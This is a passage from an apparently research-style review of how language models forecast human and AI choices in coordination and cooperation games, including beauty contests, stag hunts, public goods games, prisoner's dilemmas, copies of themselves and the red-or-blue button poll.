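| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.3 | 22.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.0 | 4.2 | 23.9 |
| The students themselves | 54.1 | 55.1 | 44.0 |
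| **Average the students actually chose** | **27.1** | **36.7** | **29.3** |

All five models guessed lower than the students in all three conditions. But in six of the fifteen cases, the forecast implied by the model's guess was still too high, meaning it underestimated how clever the students were. In fourteen of the fifteen, the model's implied forecast was more accurate than the one implied by the students' own guesses. Only Llama consistently guessed as if people were much cleverer than they were.

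All of this assumes that the models best-respond to their forecasts, but a player can also guess too low by forecasting well and then misusing the forecast. Somebody who correctly expects an average of 37 should guess about 24, but might multiply by two-thirds once too often and guess 16. A model may also make no forecast and just recall that the textbook answer is 0. When Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the models' explanations, 487 of Llama's 800 explanations either stated the equilibrium or repeated the reasoning to infinity.

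The two-player version shows that models can err in using a forecast, separately from any error in the forecast itself. With two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so 0 can never lose and no forecast is needed. Claude Sonnet 4 still averaged 21.7 against first-year students, and GPT-4o averaged 26.0. None of the 500 explanations in the two-player conditions identified 0 as safe whatever the other player does.

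The evidence that models can use a forecast is better in larger groups. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) told six models what the other players had chosen and asked each model for the best reply 25 times. All six answered appropriately. When the same models chose without this information, those trained to reason at length reasoned at least one or two levels deeper than the others, and often deeper than people do. A very low guess from these models therefore more likely reflects their forecast of the other players' choices than an inability to respond to that forecast. However, answering a direct question about the best reply is easier than considering that question unprompted.

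The prompt that Alekseenko and colleagues used also makes the results harder to interpret, because it told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that took this literally would guess as a first-year student would, instead of trying to beat one. Still, all five models adjusted to their opponents. They guessed lower against a conference audience than against first-year students, and lower against people who scored high on a test of cognitive reflection than against those who scored low.

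### Contributions that stay up

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that a model retrieves a fixed level of reasoning for each kind of game. He tested one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, in 360 settings that combined six model sizes, five temperatures (which control how random the answers are), two levels of numerical precision, base and instruction-tuned versions, and three ways of framing the game.

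The main game was a public goods game without a threshold. Four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token put in the common pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player. Because givers got back only 0.4 of each token, a selfish player would give nothing. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. With the models, contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. They fell in only a few settings, all involving one small model under competitive framing, and by at most 0.63 tokens a round.

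To find out why, Teo told models the others' average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of two, and recorded how much they gave. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 more, depending on temperature, and the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more. People who cooperate conditionally give about 0.5 to 0.7 more. Because the largest model reacted about as strongly as these people do, Teo infers that its shortcoming is that it doesn't revise its beliefs from round to round.

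The probe can't show what the model expects others to contribute, because the model never made a forecast. Teo describes the probe as getting the model to state a belief, but the experimenter supplied the average contribution. He also calls the model's reply a best response, although the reply that earns the most in this game is always 0. In the repeated game, the other players were copies of the model, so a player who forecast steady contributions was right if the copies' contributions weren't falling. Steady giving among copies is weak evidence about what a model would expect from four people.

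*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) shows a sharper contrast with people and extends it beyond Qwen. Eight of eleven models contributed close to the human level in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven of the eleven contributed more in the last round than in the first. When the researchers replaced the models with a simple rule that copies how conditional cooperators respond to others, contributions fell from 48% of the endowment to 7%. So playing against agents of the same kind doesn't by itself keep contributions up. The first-round result is the relevant one for a threshold game played once, and it is fairly encouraging, though it too concerns the models' choices and not their forecasts.

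Teo's beauty-contest results show another problem that averages hide, which is that each model's guesses fell at one or two points, while human guesses cluster at several levels. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 44.44 at every temperature, which would be the best response only if the average guess were about 67. Raising the temperature spread a model's answers around its usual one but did not produce the human mixture of types.

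### Ranking people well and misjudging their promises

*Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict people's choices as probabilities and scored the predictions, though not in a threshold game. 42 students at a Chinese university each played six rounds with each of five AI agents, all versions of GPT-4o with different personalities. The student and the agent could talk before every round. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator 0. Eight open models that took no part in the games then predicted each student's choices.

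When given the students' earlier decisions, the models usually predicted a higher probability of cooperation for rounds in which a student cooperated than for rounds in which a student defected. They ranked about 80% of such pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all the rounds they predicted with the full record and dialogue, the average forecast rate of cooperation was 0.1 points below the actual rate.

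A forecast that ranks people well can still get their average wrong, and one with a good average can be wrong about nearly everyone. Here the average was good partly because errors cancelled out. Students cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable agent and 54.5% with the extraverted one, but the models forecast 64.5% and 63.1%. The second error is large enough to change the better choice in a five-player stag hunt with a threshold of four, where Stag is better than Hare only if each other player's chance of choosing Stag is above 0.61. A forecast of 63.1% gives Stag an expected payoff of 2.12, but at the true rate of 54.5% the payoff is 1.53, less than the certain 2 from Hare.

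Promises misled the models more seriously. Of the students' statements about their next move, 96% promised cooperation, and students broke 27.6% of those promises. Seeing the conversation raised the models' accuracy from 76% to 95% when students kept their word and lowered it from 65% to 17% when they didn't. Overall accuracy barely changed because students kept their word more often than they broke it, so the gains offset the larger losses.

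The clearest case is a student who announced a move they had not yet made in that game. Given only the record, the models forecast a 13% chance that the student would follow through. Adding the conversation raised the forecast to 69%, but students followed through 40% of the time. These figures are based on only 53 rounds from 20 students. When Zhang and colleagues also added a list of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds, the forecast fell to 40%.

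Players could gain by making these promises even if they planned to break them, which was Aumann's worry. The same is true of a promise to pay toward a threshold public good. Trusting promises would be less of a mistake in a stag hunt where Hare always pays 2, because a player who plans to choose Hare gains nothing by persuading the other to choose Stag.

GPT-5, a stronger model, showed a similar weakness in predicting defection. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann gave GPT-5 and paid human forecasters the same transcripts of players talking before three standard laboratory games. Both struggled to anticipate defection. GPT-5 predicted the players' moves better overall, but nearly all of its advantage came from spotting people who would cooperate.

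### Too rational or too generous

The claim that models overrate human rationality dates back to 2024 models. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two gambles people would choose, and compared the answers with human choices on 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. GPT-4o's predictions for monkeys were less rational and closer to what people did.

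Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 Turbo better at predicting which gambles were more popular but worse at predicting how many people took them. Its correlation with human choices rose from 0.60 to 0.64, but its mean squared error also rose, from 0.137 to 0.160. With reasoning, its answers were nearly all-or-nothing, so it in effect predicted that everyone would take a gamble that perhaps 70% of people took.

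Gambles involve no other player, so these results don't show what models expect people to believe about each other. Newer models also don't fit the description well. The eight that Zhang and colleagues tested, including Qwen and Gemma releases from 2026, forecast plenty of cooperation in a game where a selfish player can never gain by cooperating in a single round. GPT-5's remaining errors were mostly failures to predict defection. Models that reason at length still reason through many steps in the beauty contest, so newer models may overestimate how far ahead people think without assuming that people are selfish.

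The evidence for the opposite error, overrating human generosity, comes mostly from models' own choices. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Anyone who used these models to simulate people meeting new partners would greatly overestimate cooperation. The models may not predict that much cooperation from people, however, since a player can cooperate while doubting that others will.

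*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) covers the stag hunt more closely. The researchers had three small open models play 121 games that over five hundred visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played in an earlier experiment. Averaged over all the games, people cooperated 48% of the time, Llama 40%, Qwen 57% and Mistral 72%. Llama matched the human pattern best, but only after the researchers had guided its reasoning and used another model to filter out illogical answers. When they simply asked for a choice, Llama's cooperation looked almost random.

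The earlier experiment sorted its participants into types, each with a simple rule. Under these rules, optimists (20% of people) and trustful players (17%) choose Stag in the stag hunts on the grid, while pessimists (21%) and envious players (30%) choose Hare. If the remaining 12%, who followed no clear rule, split evenly, about 43% of people choose Stag. One of these games pays 10 for joint Stag, 0 for Stag alone and 5 for Hare, which are 2.5 times the payoffs in the two-player hunt at the start of this report. Its cut-off belief is 1/2, which is above 43%, so a player facing these people should choose Hare. Mistral behaved much like the optimists, so a forecast based on its choices would favour Stag.

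### Which way each error pushes a threshold forecast

In the beauty contest, crediting people with more reasoning always lowers the forecast. In a stag hunt, the effect depends on the threshold. In the five-player hunt where level-0 players toss a coin, everyone at a higher level chooses Stag when three hunters are needed and Hare when four are. If 30% of people toss a coin, 85% choose Stag in the first case and 15% in the second. A model that treats everyone as reasoning above level 0 will forecast 100% and 0%, which overestimates Stag in the easy hunt and underestimates it in the hard one. People in the experiments by Heinemann and colleagues made the opposite errors, so the model's forecasts could be far from people's behaviour in both easy and hard hunts.

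A model could also assume that rational people will choose Stag because everyone does best when all choose it. It would then overestimate how many people choose Stag, even at strict thresholds. This is one reason we can't infer what a model will predict in a stag hunt from a finding that it "assumes people are rational."

In a threshold public goods game, a model that overrates people's rationality will usually predict too few contributions. In the five-player example with a threshold of three, level-1 players contribute and level-2 players don't, so a model that mistakes five level-1 players for level-2 players will predict that no one contributes, when in fact all five do.

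Overrating generosity raises the forecast in both games, as does trusting non-binding promises, but the effect on the model's own choice differs. In the stag hunt, a higher forecast can only make Stag look better. In the public goods game, a forecast that is too high can lead to error in either direction. Suppose each of the others will pay with probability 0.5, which makes paying worthwhile. A model that forecasts 0.8 puts its chance of being pivotal at about 0.15, below the 0.2 it needs, so it free-rides. If the true probability is 0.2 and the model forecasts 0.5, it pays when it shouldn't.

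A model that treats people as more alike than they are can overestimate or underestimate the chance that a hunt succeeds. If 70% of people choose Stag and the model predicts that everyone will, it will put the chance that the other four players all join a five-player hunt at 100%, when it is actually 24%. This is an overestimate that matters if the hunt needs all five. If 30% choose Stag and the model predicts that nobody will, it will stay out of a five-player hunt that needs only two, although the chance that at least one of the other four joins is 76%.

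## How models forecast other AI systems and copies of themselves

A model's training text covers decades of experiments with human players but nothing about models released after it, so it has less information for predicting an AI's choice than a person's. When it plays a copy of itself, it can try to predict the copy's choice by working out its own, an advantage human players lack. As with forecasts of people, the evidence is mostly indirect, coming from models' guesses in other games, their choices under different descriptions of the opponent, and their ratings of how similar they are to each other.

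### More rational than a person, or similar to oneself

A model might predict that an AI will play differently from a person, on the assumption that the AI is more rational. It might also assume that the AI reasons the way it does, so their choices will tend to match. These two assumptions can lead to different choices in the same game.

As with people, expecting an AI to be more rational pushes a stag hunt forecast closer to all Stag or all Hare, depending on the payoffs. In the two-player hunt where Hare yields 3, Hare is the best response to a partner who chooses by coin toss, and it remains the best response at every later step of reasoning. A model that expects an AI to reason this way will therefore forecast Hare. When Hare yields 1, it will forecast Stag.

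Suppose Hare yields 3 again, but the other player will match the model's choice with probability b and will otherwise choose Hare. Stag then yields 4b on average, so it does at least as well as Hare when b is at least 3/4. If the other player instead tosses a coin in the remaining cases, b only needs to be at least 1/2. With an exact copy, b is 1, and Stag is the better choice in every stag hunt because both players will choose Stag or both will choose Hare.

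This argument relies on evidential decision theory, in which a player's own choice counts as evidence about the other's. Under causal decision theory, players ignore the match between their choices unless one causes the other. The disagreement matters most in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a causal reasoner defects even against an exact copy. In the stag hunt, a causal reasoner chooses Stag if they expect a copy to choose Stag and Hare if they expect it to choose Hare, but knowing that the choices will match doesn't settle which one to expect.

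*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proves that exact copies who are evidential reasoners will follow whichever strategy earns each of them the most when all of them follow it. In the threshold public goods game with five players, a threshold of three, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, each copy gets 8 if all pay and 0 if none do. So they should all pay rather than all keep their money, even though four payments would still meet the threshold. If the copies can randomise separately, they do slightly better by each paying with probability 0.91, which earns each about 8.1 on average. Independent players earn about 7.5 in the better symmetric equilibrium.

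### Deeper reasoning against AI opponents

*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that models expect AI to reason more deeply than people. It tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, on the beauty contest, a money request game, and a new matrix game that the models could not have memorised. In the money request game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, plus 20 more for asking exactly one shekel less than the other. The matrix game gives each player six unlabelled options.

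The researchers first told the models how many levels of reasoning their opponents used and checked whether the models chose the best response. Most could do so at fairly deep levels, though models trained to reason did clearly better. Many errors in the beauty contest were arithmetic mistakes, and accepting answers within 10% of the correct number instead of 5% often improved scores noticeably. Models can often use a forecast they are given, as Kader and Lee also found.

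When the models chose their own reasoning depth against human opponents, six of the eight most often stopped at level 3 or 4. Some reasoned to a higher level and then returned to a lower one. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking did this in 37% of runs, and in one it explained that most people use only one or two levels.

Another version of the beauty contest had 11 players and a target of two-thirds of the average, and its prompts described different opponents. The table shows the guess that corresponds to each model's most common level.

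| Model | Against people | Against LLMs | Against "yourself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 (thinking) | 22 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22 | 0 | 0 |

Every model guessed lower against LLMs than against people. Some responses gave the reason that LLMs learn from human data and so probably reason one level deeper than humans, so the model responding should go deeper still. But the prompt had described these levels of reasoning and told the models to use them, so the experiment doesn't show that they would reason about opponents this way unprompted.

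The zeros against "yourself" don't show which of the two ideas the models relied on. A model that expects equally rational opponents will reason its way down to 0. A model that expects its copies to choose the same number as it does, and then best-responds, will also reach 0, because it could beat any higher shared number by going lower. But a model that assumes its copies will match any number it picks has no reason to prefer 0, since they tie whatever the number is.

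Whether 0 is a good guess also depends on what the copies have been told about their opponents. Against people, o3 most often reasons at a level that corresponds to a guess of 22. A player facing copies of o3 that have been told they are playing people should therefore guess about 15. Forecasting a copy's guess requires knowing its prompt as well as how it reasons.

Of the three games, the matrix game is closest to a stag hunt. Both players always receive the same payoff, and there are two stable outcomes, worth 96 and 94 to each. Aiming for 96 is riskier, because it yields only 18 if the other player aims for 94, while aiming for 94 still yields 83 if the other player aims for 96. If the other player is sure to aim for one of these two outcomes, aiming for 96 is the better choice only when the other is at least 85% likely to do the same. Against an opponent described as an expert, the models'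 choices leaned toward what Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli call "the highest value response". If that means the option worth 96, the models were either very confident that an expert would aim for the best joint outcome or were drawn to the largest number.

Deeper reasoning doesn't solve the coordination problem in this game. If both players start from random play and reason six levels up, one aims for 96 and the other for 94, and each gets 18.

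Matching is harmful in the money request game. Two copies that ask for the same amount never earn the bonus, and either could do better by asking for a different amount. In equilibrium, players randomise over requests from 15 to 20, but the models kept to one or a few numbers, even at a higher temperature. Copies would face a similar problem in a public goods game where only three of five players need to pay. If they always chose alike, either all five would pay and two payments would be wasted, or none would pay and the group would lose the benefit.

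### What models do with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues more directly tested the idea that "it will reason as I do". In the prompt, they gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly it and the other player reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told it that the other player could see the score and that both were trying to maximise their own points. Each model answered ten times at each score.

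The first experiment used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player received 2 for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection, while a lone defector received 3. If the other player matches with probability b and otherwise defects, the expected payoff is 2b for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so an evidential reasoner should switch to cooperation at a similarity of 50%. Without a similarity score, eight of nine models defected almost every time. Six of those eight moved to full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash switched more sharply, close to the 50% threshold. It and most other models explained their choices by their own payoffs and rarely by the welfare of the pair.

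GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score. Even at 100%, it argued that two players who reason alike will both see that defection is better. It accepted that the choices would match, but held that its own decision couldn't change the other player's. Two models can therefore agree about their similarity and still make opposite forecasts. This may become less common, since Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more.

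The researchers tested five of the models in the stag hunt. These models often chose Stag even without a similarity score, so a high score could increase cooperation only a little. Low scores had more effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose Stag less often at any score below 80% than when the prompt didn't mention similarity, but it still chose Stag at least half the time at 0%. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of choosing Stag didn't rise steadily with similarity, and the researchers found no game-theoretic explanation for this.

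A score of 0% can mean that the other player always does the opposite, in which case a player who chooses Stag will always hunt alone and should choose Hare instead. It can also mean that the other player's reasoning is unrelated, which is no reason to expect Stag less often than usual. Claude's choices fit the second reading better. However, the rate at which Claude chooses Stag isn't its forecast of the other player's choice. A player who best-responds to a fixed forecast randomises only if that forecast is exactly at the cut-off belief. A rate between 50% and 100% therefore more likely reflects different reasoning on different runs, or deliberate hedging.

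Similarity had less effect in a public goods game with three players and no threshold. Each player had one unit to contribute, and each unit contributed returned half a unit to every player. Claude never contributed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 contributed at most 42% of the time at any similarity score. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, when similarity was 60% or higher.

Kundu and colleagues suggest that a similarity of 50% to each of two other players leaves only a 25% chance that both follow. But in this game, even one follower raises the return. Contributing costs 1 and returns 0.5, plus another 0.5 for each player who follows. If each follows with probability b, the expected return is 0.5 + b, which covers the cost when b is at least 1/2, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs therefore don't justify the models' reluctance to contribute.

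It would be justified in a threshold game that needs everyone. In a three-player stag hunt, Stag earns 4 if all three choose it and 0 otherwise, while Hare always earns 2. If each of the other two players independently matches a choice of Stag with probability b, and otherwise chooses Hare, the chance of success is b². Stag is then worthwhile only when b is at least 0.71, compared with 0.5 for two players. The cut-off stays at 0.5 if the others always act together, but pairwise scores don't show whether they do.

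Wording also changed Gemma 4's choices in the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the opponent differed instead of the percentage by which it was similar, the model cooperated only if the difference was 0%. A player with a stable forecast should make the same choice whether the opponent is described as 90% similar or 10% different.

### Telling a model that it faces itself

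A model told that another player shares its name might behave differently because it favours itself or because it infers that a copy will choose as it does. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) separates these explanations using more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, which suggests that they responded to the expected match in choices and not to the name.

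Telling a model only that its opponent shares its name has inconsistent effects. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), models played 20 rounds of a public goods game without a threshold. In each round, players received 10 points and could contribute any number of them. The prompt identified the opponent either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name. In the first two experiments, the name was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

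In the first experiment, the effect of telling a model that its opponent was itself depended on the instructions. When both players had instructions to prioritise collective welfare, this lowered GPT-4o's average contribution by 2.3 points and Qwen3's by 2.8. When both had instructions to maximise their own payoff, it raised the averages by 3.0 and 2.6 points respectively. When the prompt gave both players only the rules, it changed no model's average by much more than half a point.

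The gap was already 2 to 3 points in the first round for every model but Llama, so it can't just be a reaction to the other player's moves. One possibility is that a model with selfish instructions expects a copy to see the benefit of cooperating, while a model with cooperative instructions allows for the chance that a copy will exploit it. Long and Teplica suspect that the models took their own abilities into account, but the models rarely discussed playing themselves.

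The prompt repeated the opponent's name in every round, which may have caused some of the effect. Sonnet 4 occasionally treated the repetition as a hint, and in one game its output referred to the "SEVENTH reminder". In the second experiment, the researchers reworded the instructions, removed the reminders and no longer asked for reasoning. The effects shrank, and the opponent's name now mostly lowered contributions by GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, even under selfish instructions.

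In the third experiment, four real copies played each other. Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions gave up to almost 2.5 points more when told it was playing itself, the reverse of the earlier result. Llama with selfish instructions gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Telling agents that they are copies is therefore an unreliable way to make them cooperate. Their contributions also don't show whether being told this raised or lowered their forecasts of what the other copies would give.

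### Equal coordination scores can hide opposite forecasts

The largest collection of stag hunts between models is in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models. In both of its versions, Hare pays more when the other player chooses Stag:

| Version | Both Stag | Stag alone | Hare against Stag | Both Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
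| Risky | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

If the other player chooses Stag with probability q, the expected payoff in the standard version is 4q for Stag and 3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2 for Hare. Stag is at least as good when 3q ≥ 2, so the cut-off belief is 2/3. In the risky version, the expected payoff is 5q for Stag and 4q + 3(1 − q) = q + 3 for Hare, so the cut-off is 3/4.

A best-responding player who chose Stag in a single-round game would therefore expect the other player to choose Stag with a probability of at least 2/3 or 3/4. But the benchmark doesn't support that inference for AI opponents. Its stag hunts were repeated games, so a player might choose Stag early to encourage Stag later. The prompt also mentioned only "another player", which could have been a person. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, faced only scripted strategies, while the other 16 played each other and themselves.

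The supplement also omits how often the models chose Stag. Its coordination rates count any matching choices, including joint Hare. If players choose independently, two who each choose Stag 80% of the time match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of rounds, and so do two who each choose it 20% of the time. In the standard version, the best response is Stag against the first kind of player and Hare against the second.

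Across the six coordination games, which also included matching pennies and battle of the sexes, the 25 models' coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the paper's supplement, these rates pool ten cooperation games, including public goods games, although the paper sometimes presents them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Affonso concludes that the models have similar strategic competence but very different cooperative dispositions. In stag hunts, however, similar coordination scores don't show similar strategic competence, because a group that always hunts hare scores as well as one that always hunts stag.

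The cooperation rates don't show what a model expects its partner to do. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a selfish player should defect whatever it expects, so a low rate needn't reflect a pessimistic forecast. GPT-5 Nano might still cooperate reliably in a stag hunt, where a selfish player does best by cooperating if it expects its partner to cooperate.

Knowledge about other models can go out of date quickly. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A forecast based on the company's name or an older version could be wrong by about 50 percentage points.

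### How well models predict themselves and each other

Kundu and colleagues also provide indirect evidence on whether models can judge how similar another model is to them. They collected five models' answers to four sets of questions, covering personality, moral choices, decision theory and expert knowledge, and measured how often the models' answers agreed. They then showed each model another model's answers and explanations and asked how similar the two models were. The judging model didn't see its own answers, so it had to estimate what they would have been.

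The models mostly rated themselves as very similar to the others. They erred most on expert questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a difficult test, where they often gave different answers but still rated themselves as alike. The ratings fell when the models were shown only the answers, without the explanations. The models may have overlooked their different conclusions because they explained their answers in similar ways.

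These ratings changed how the models played the prisoner's dilemma. With scores based on actual agreement on the expert questions, the models defected almost every time and earned an average of 1.02 points. They earned 1.62 when the scores were based on their own ratings, compared with 2 for joint cooperation. The overestimate helped them because it affected both players.

Overestimating the chance that the other player will match its choice could lower a model's payoff in a stag hunt if the other player doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose Hare yields 2, and Stag yields 4 if both players choose it and 0 otherwise. If a model predicts a match with probability 0.9 when the real probability is 0.3, its predicted average payoff from Stag is 3.6, but the actual average is 1.2. Agreement on exam questions may be a poor predictor of agreement in a stag hunt, but most of the models didn't seem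 to distinguish relevant similarity scores from irrelevant ones. Gemini and Claude cooperated more at higher scores even when the prompt said that the scores came from random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively.

Research on self-knowledge has had mixed results. Long and Teplica report that Panickssery and colleagues found models could distinguish their own text from that of others. Davidson and colleagues found that models could not consistently pick out their own answers and seemed to pick the best answer instead. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky economic choices, and the models could describe this tendency accurately even though the training data never described it. Knowing one's own tendencies is closer to what a stag hunt requires than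 recognizing one's own text, since a model that knows it takes risks can infer that its copies will too.

A model that knows exactly how often it chooses Stag may still be unable to predict what a copy will choose on a given run. If it chooses Stag on half of its runs, two copies that randomise separately will match only half the time. A model that assumes a copy will make the same choice it does would be certain of a match and wrong half the time. It should instead use its own rate of choosing Stag as the probability that the copy will choose Stag.

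### What people expect from AI opponents

In a group that includes people, a model also has to consider what those people expect from AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player beauty contest with a target of two-thirds of the average, in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. The students played once against other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude, with a £3 prize each time. They guessed 29 on average against each other and 23 against the models. More of them chose 0 against the models, mainly those who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tasks.

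Both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, guessed 50. They were far weaker than the models in the studies above. If the students were trying to hit the target exactly, their average guesses imply that they expected other students to average about 51 and the models about 40. The students were right to guess below 50 but overestimated how sophisticated the models were.

This mistake didn't hurt their results, because in a three-player game any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both guess 50. A wrong forecast does more harm in a stag hunt.

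Some students who chose 0 against the models cited the models' reasoning ability, while others expected the models to cooperate, a reason Barak and Costa-Gomes hadn't anticipated. Both reasons can lead to 0 in the beauty contest, since players who all choose 0 share the prize. They can lead to different choices in a stag hunt where Hare has a payoff of 3. Someone who thinks AI is cooperative may forecast Stag with probability 0.8 and choose it, while someone who thinks AI reasons step by step from the assumption that a player chooses by coin toss will forecast and choose Hare.

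A model that ignores people's beliefs about AI could make the wrong choice. Suppose it knows that 40% of people choose Stag when they play each other, so it chooses Hare. If its human partner chooses Stag because they expect AI to cooperate, the partner gets 0 and the model gets 3, when both could have had 4. The partner would then have good reason to expect less cooperation from AI.

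## The red and blue button vote

In April 2026, people began asking AI models a threshold question that had spread as a poll on Twitter. Everyone in the world votes in private by pressing a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) traces the poll to the 12-year-old son of a Twitter user and says the writer Tim Urban made it famous by reposting it.

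About 58% of nearly 100,000 respondents to the poll reportedly chose blue. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) gives a firmer figure, from a sample weighted to match American adults. Of the 562 people who got the question, 64% chose blue, 19% chose red and 17% weren't sure. Another 550 got the same question with a yellow button in place of the blue one and a purple button in place of the red, and 62% of them chose yellow. So the colours made little difference overall. (Republicans chose yellow 14 points more often than blue, perhaps because blue is the Democrats' colour. But independents chose it 14 points less often, and these groups were small.)

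Nobody in either survey risked anything. Agarwal points out that people might act differently if their lives were at stake, and that some may press blue in a poll to look good.

### When the forecast matters

A voter who cares only about surviving should press red. If blue wins, the voter lives either way, and if blue fails, the voter lives only by having pressed red. Red is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than blue and sometimes better. This holds whatever the voter expects others to press, whereas in a stag hunt the best choice depends on what a player expects the others to do.

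A voter who values every life equally, including their own, needs to forecast how others will vote. Let F be the chance that blue fails. A voter who presses blue dies if blue fails, so pressing blue adds F deaths on average. It saves lives only if that one vote decides the outcome, in which case it saves about half of humanity.

The chance that one vote decides the result depends on how likely a near-tie is. Let f be the forecast density at a blue share of 50%. With N voters, one vote is a share of 1/N, so the chance that it decides the result is about f/N. A deciding blue vote would save about N/2 people, so pressing blue saves (f/N) × (N/2) = f/2 lives on average. The population size cancels out, and blue is better if f/2 exceeds F.

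The table applies this rule to normal, bell-shaped forecasts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Mean forecast of the blue share | Lives lost on average by pressing blue (F) | Lives saved on average (f/2) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.05 | 1.11 | Blue |
| 50% | 0.50 | 3.99 | Blue |
| 42% | 0.95 | 1.11 | Blue |
| 41% | 0.96 | 0.79 | Red |
| 30% | almost 1 | 0.001 | Red |

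If the forecast blue share has a mean of 58% and eight billion people vote, each voter has about a one in 3.6 billion chance of being pivotal, but a pivotal blue vote saves four billion people. On this forecast, even a voter who values their own life at 20 times a stranger's should press blue. If the mean is 30%, a near-tie is so unlikely that pressing blue almost always just adds a death.

Blue can be the better choice even when the voter expects it to lose, as when the expected blue share is 42%. How low the expected share can go before red becomes better depends on the voter's confidence. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the switch happens at about 47.5% instead of 41.5%. If the voter treats every possible blue share as equally likely, as in the rule from global games, then F = 1/2 and f = 1, and the two choices are exactly tied.

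Agarwal mentions the possibility of a tie in a footnote but concludes that red still does better in expectation "under most priors". That isn't right for someone who values all lives equally. The conclusion holds for forecasts well below 50%, but the survey results support forecasts well above 50%.

### How models voted

The website Opper runs an "AI Roundtable" that puts a question to several models and publishes each model's vote and reasons. One large panel split 25 to 24 for blue. A second panel, with almost the same wording and many of the same models, split 20 to 19 for blue, as Opper reports. Developers differed much more than these totals suggest:

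| Developer | Blue votes, first panel | Blue votes, second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| OpenAI | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| xAI | 4 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Google | 1 of 7 | 1 of 4 |

Anthropic's models may press blue because they are more cooperative rather than more optimistic about people. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative of the 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

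Some models also changed their votes between runs, which the close totals don't show. Of the 24 models that appeared once in the first panel and also in the second, seven switched, five to red and two to blue. GPT-5.5 switched from red to blue. In smaller panels, it pressed blue in one Opper poll and red in another. Three Grok models appeared twice in the first panel, and each voted blue once and red once. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 pressed blue in every run of the standard question, including one in which Opper added "BE HONEST".

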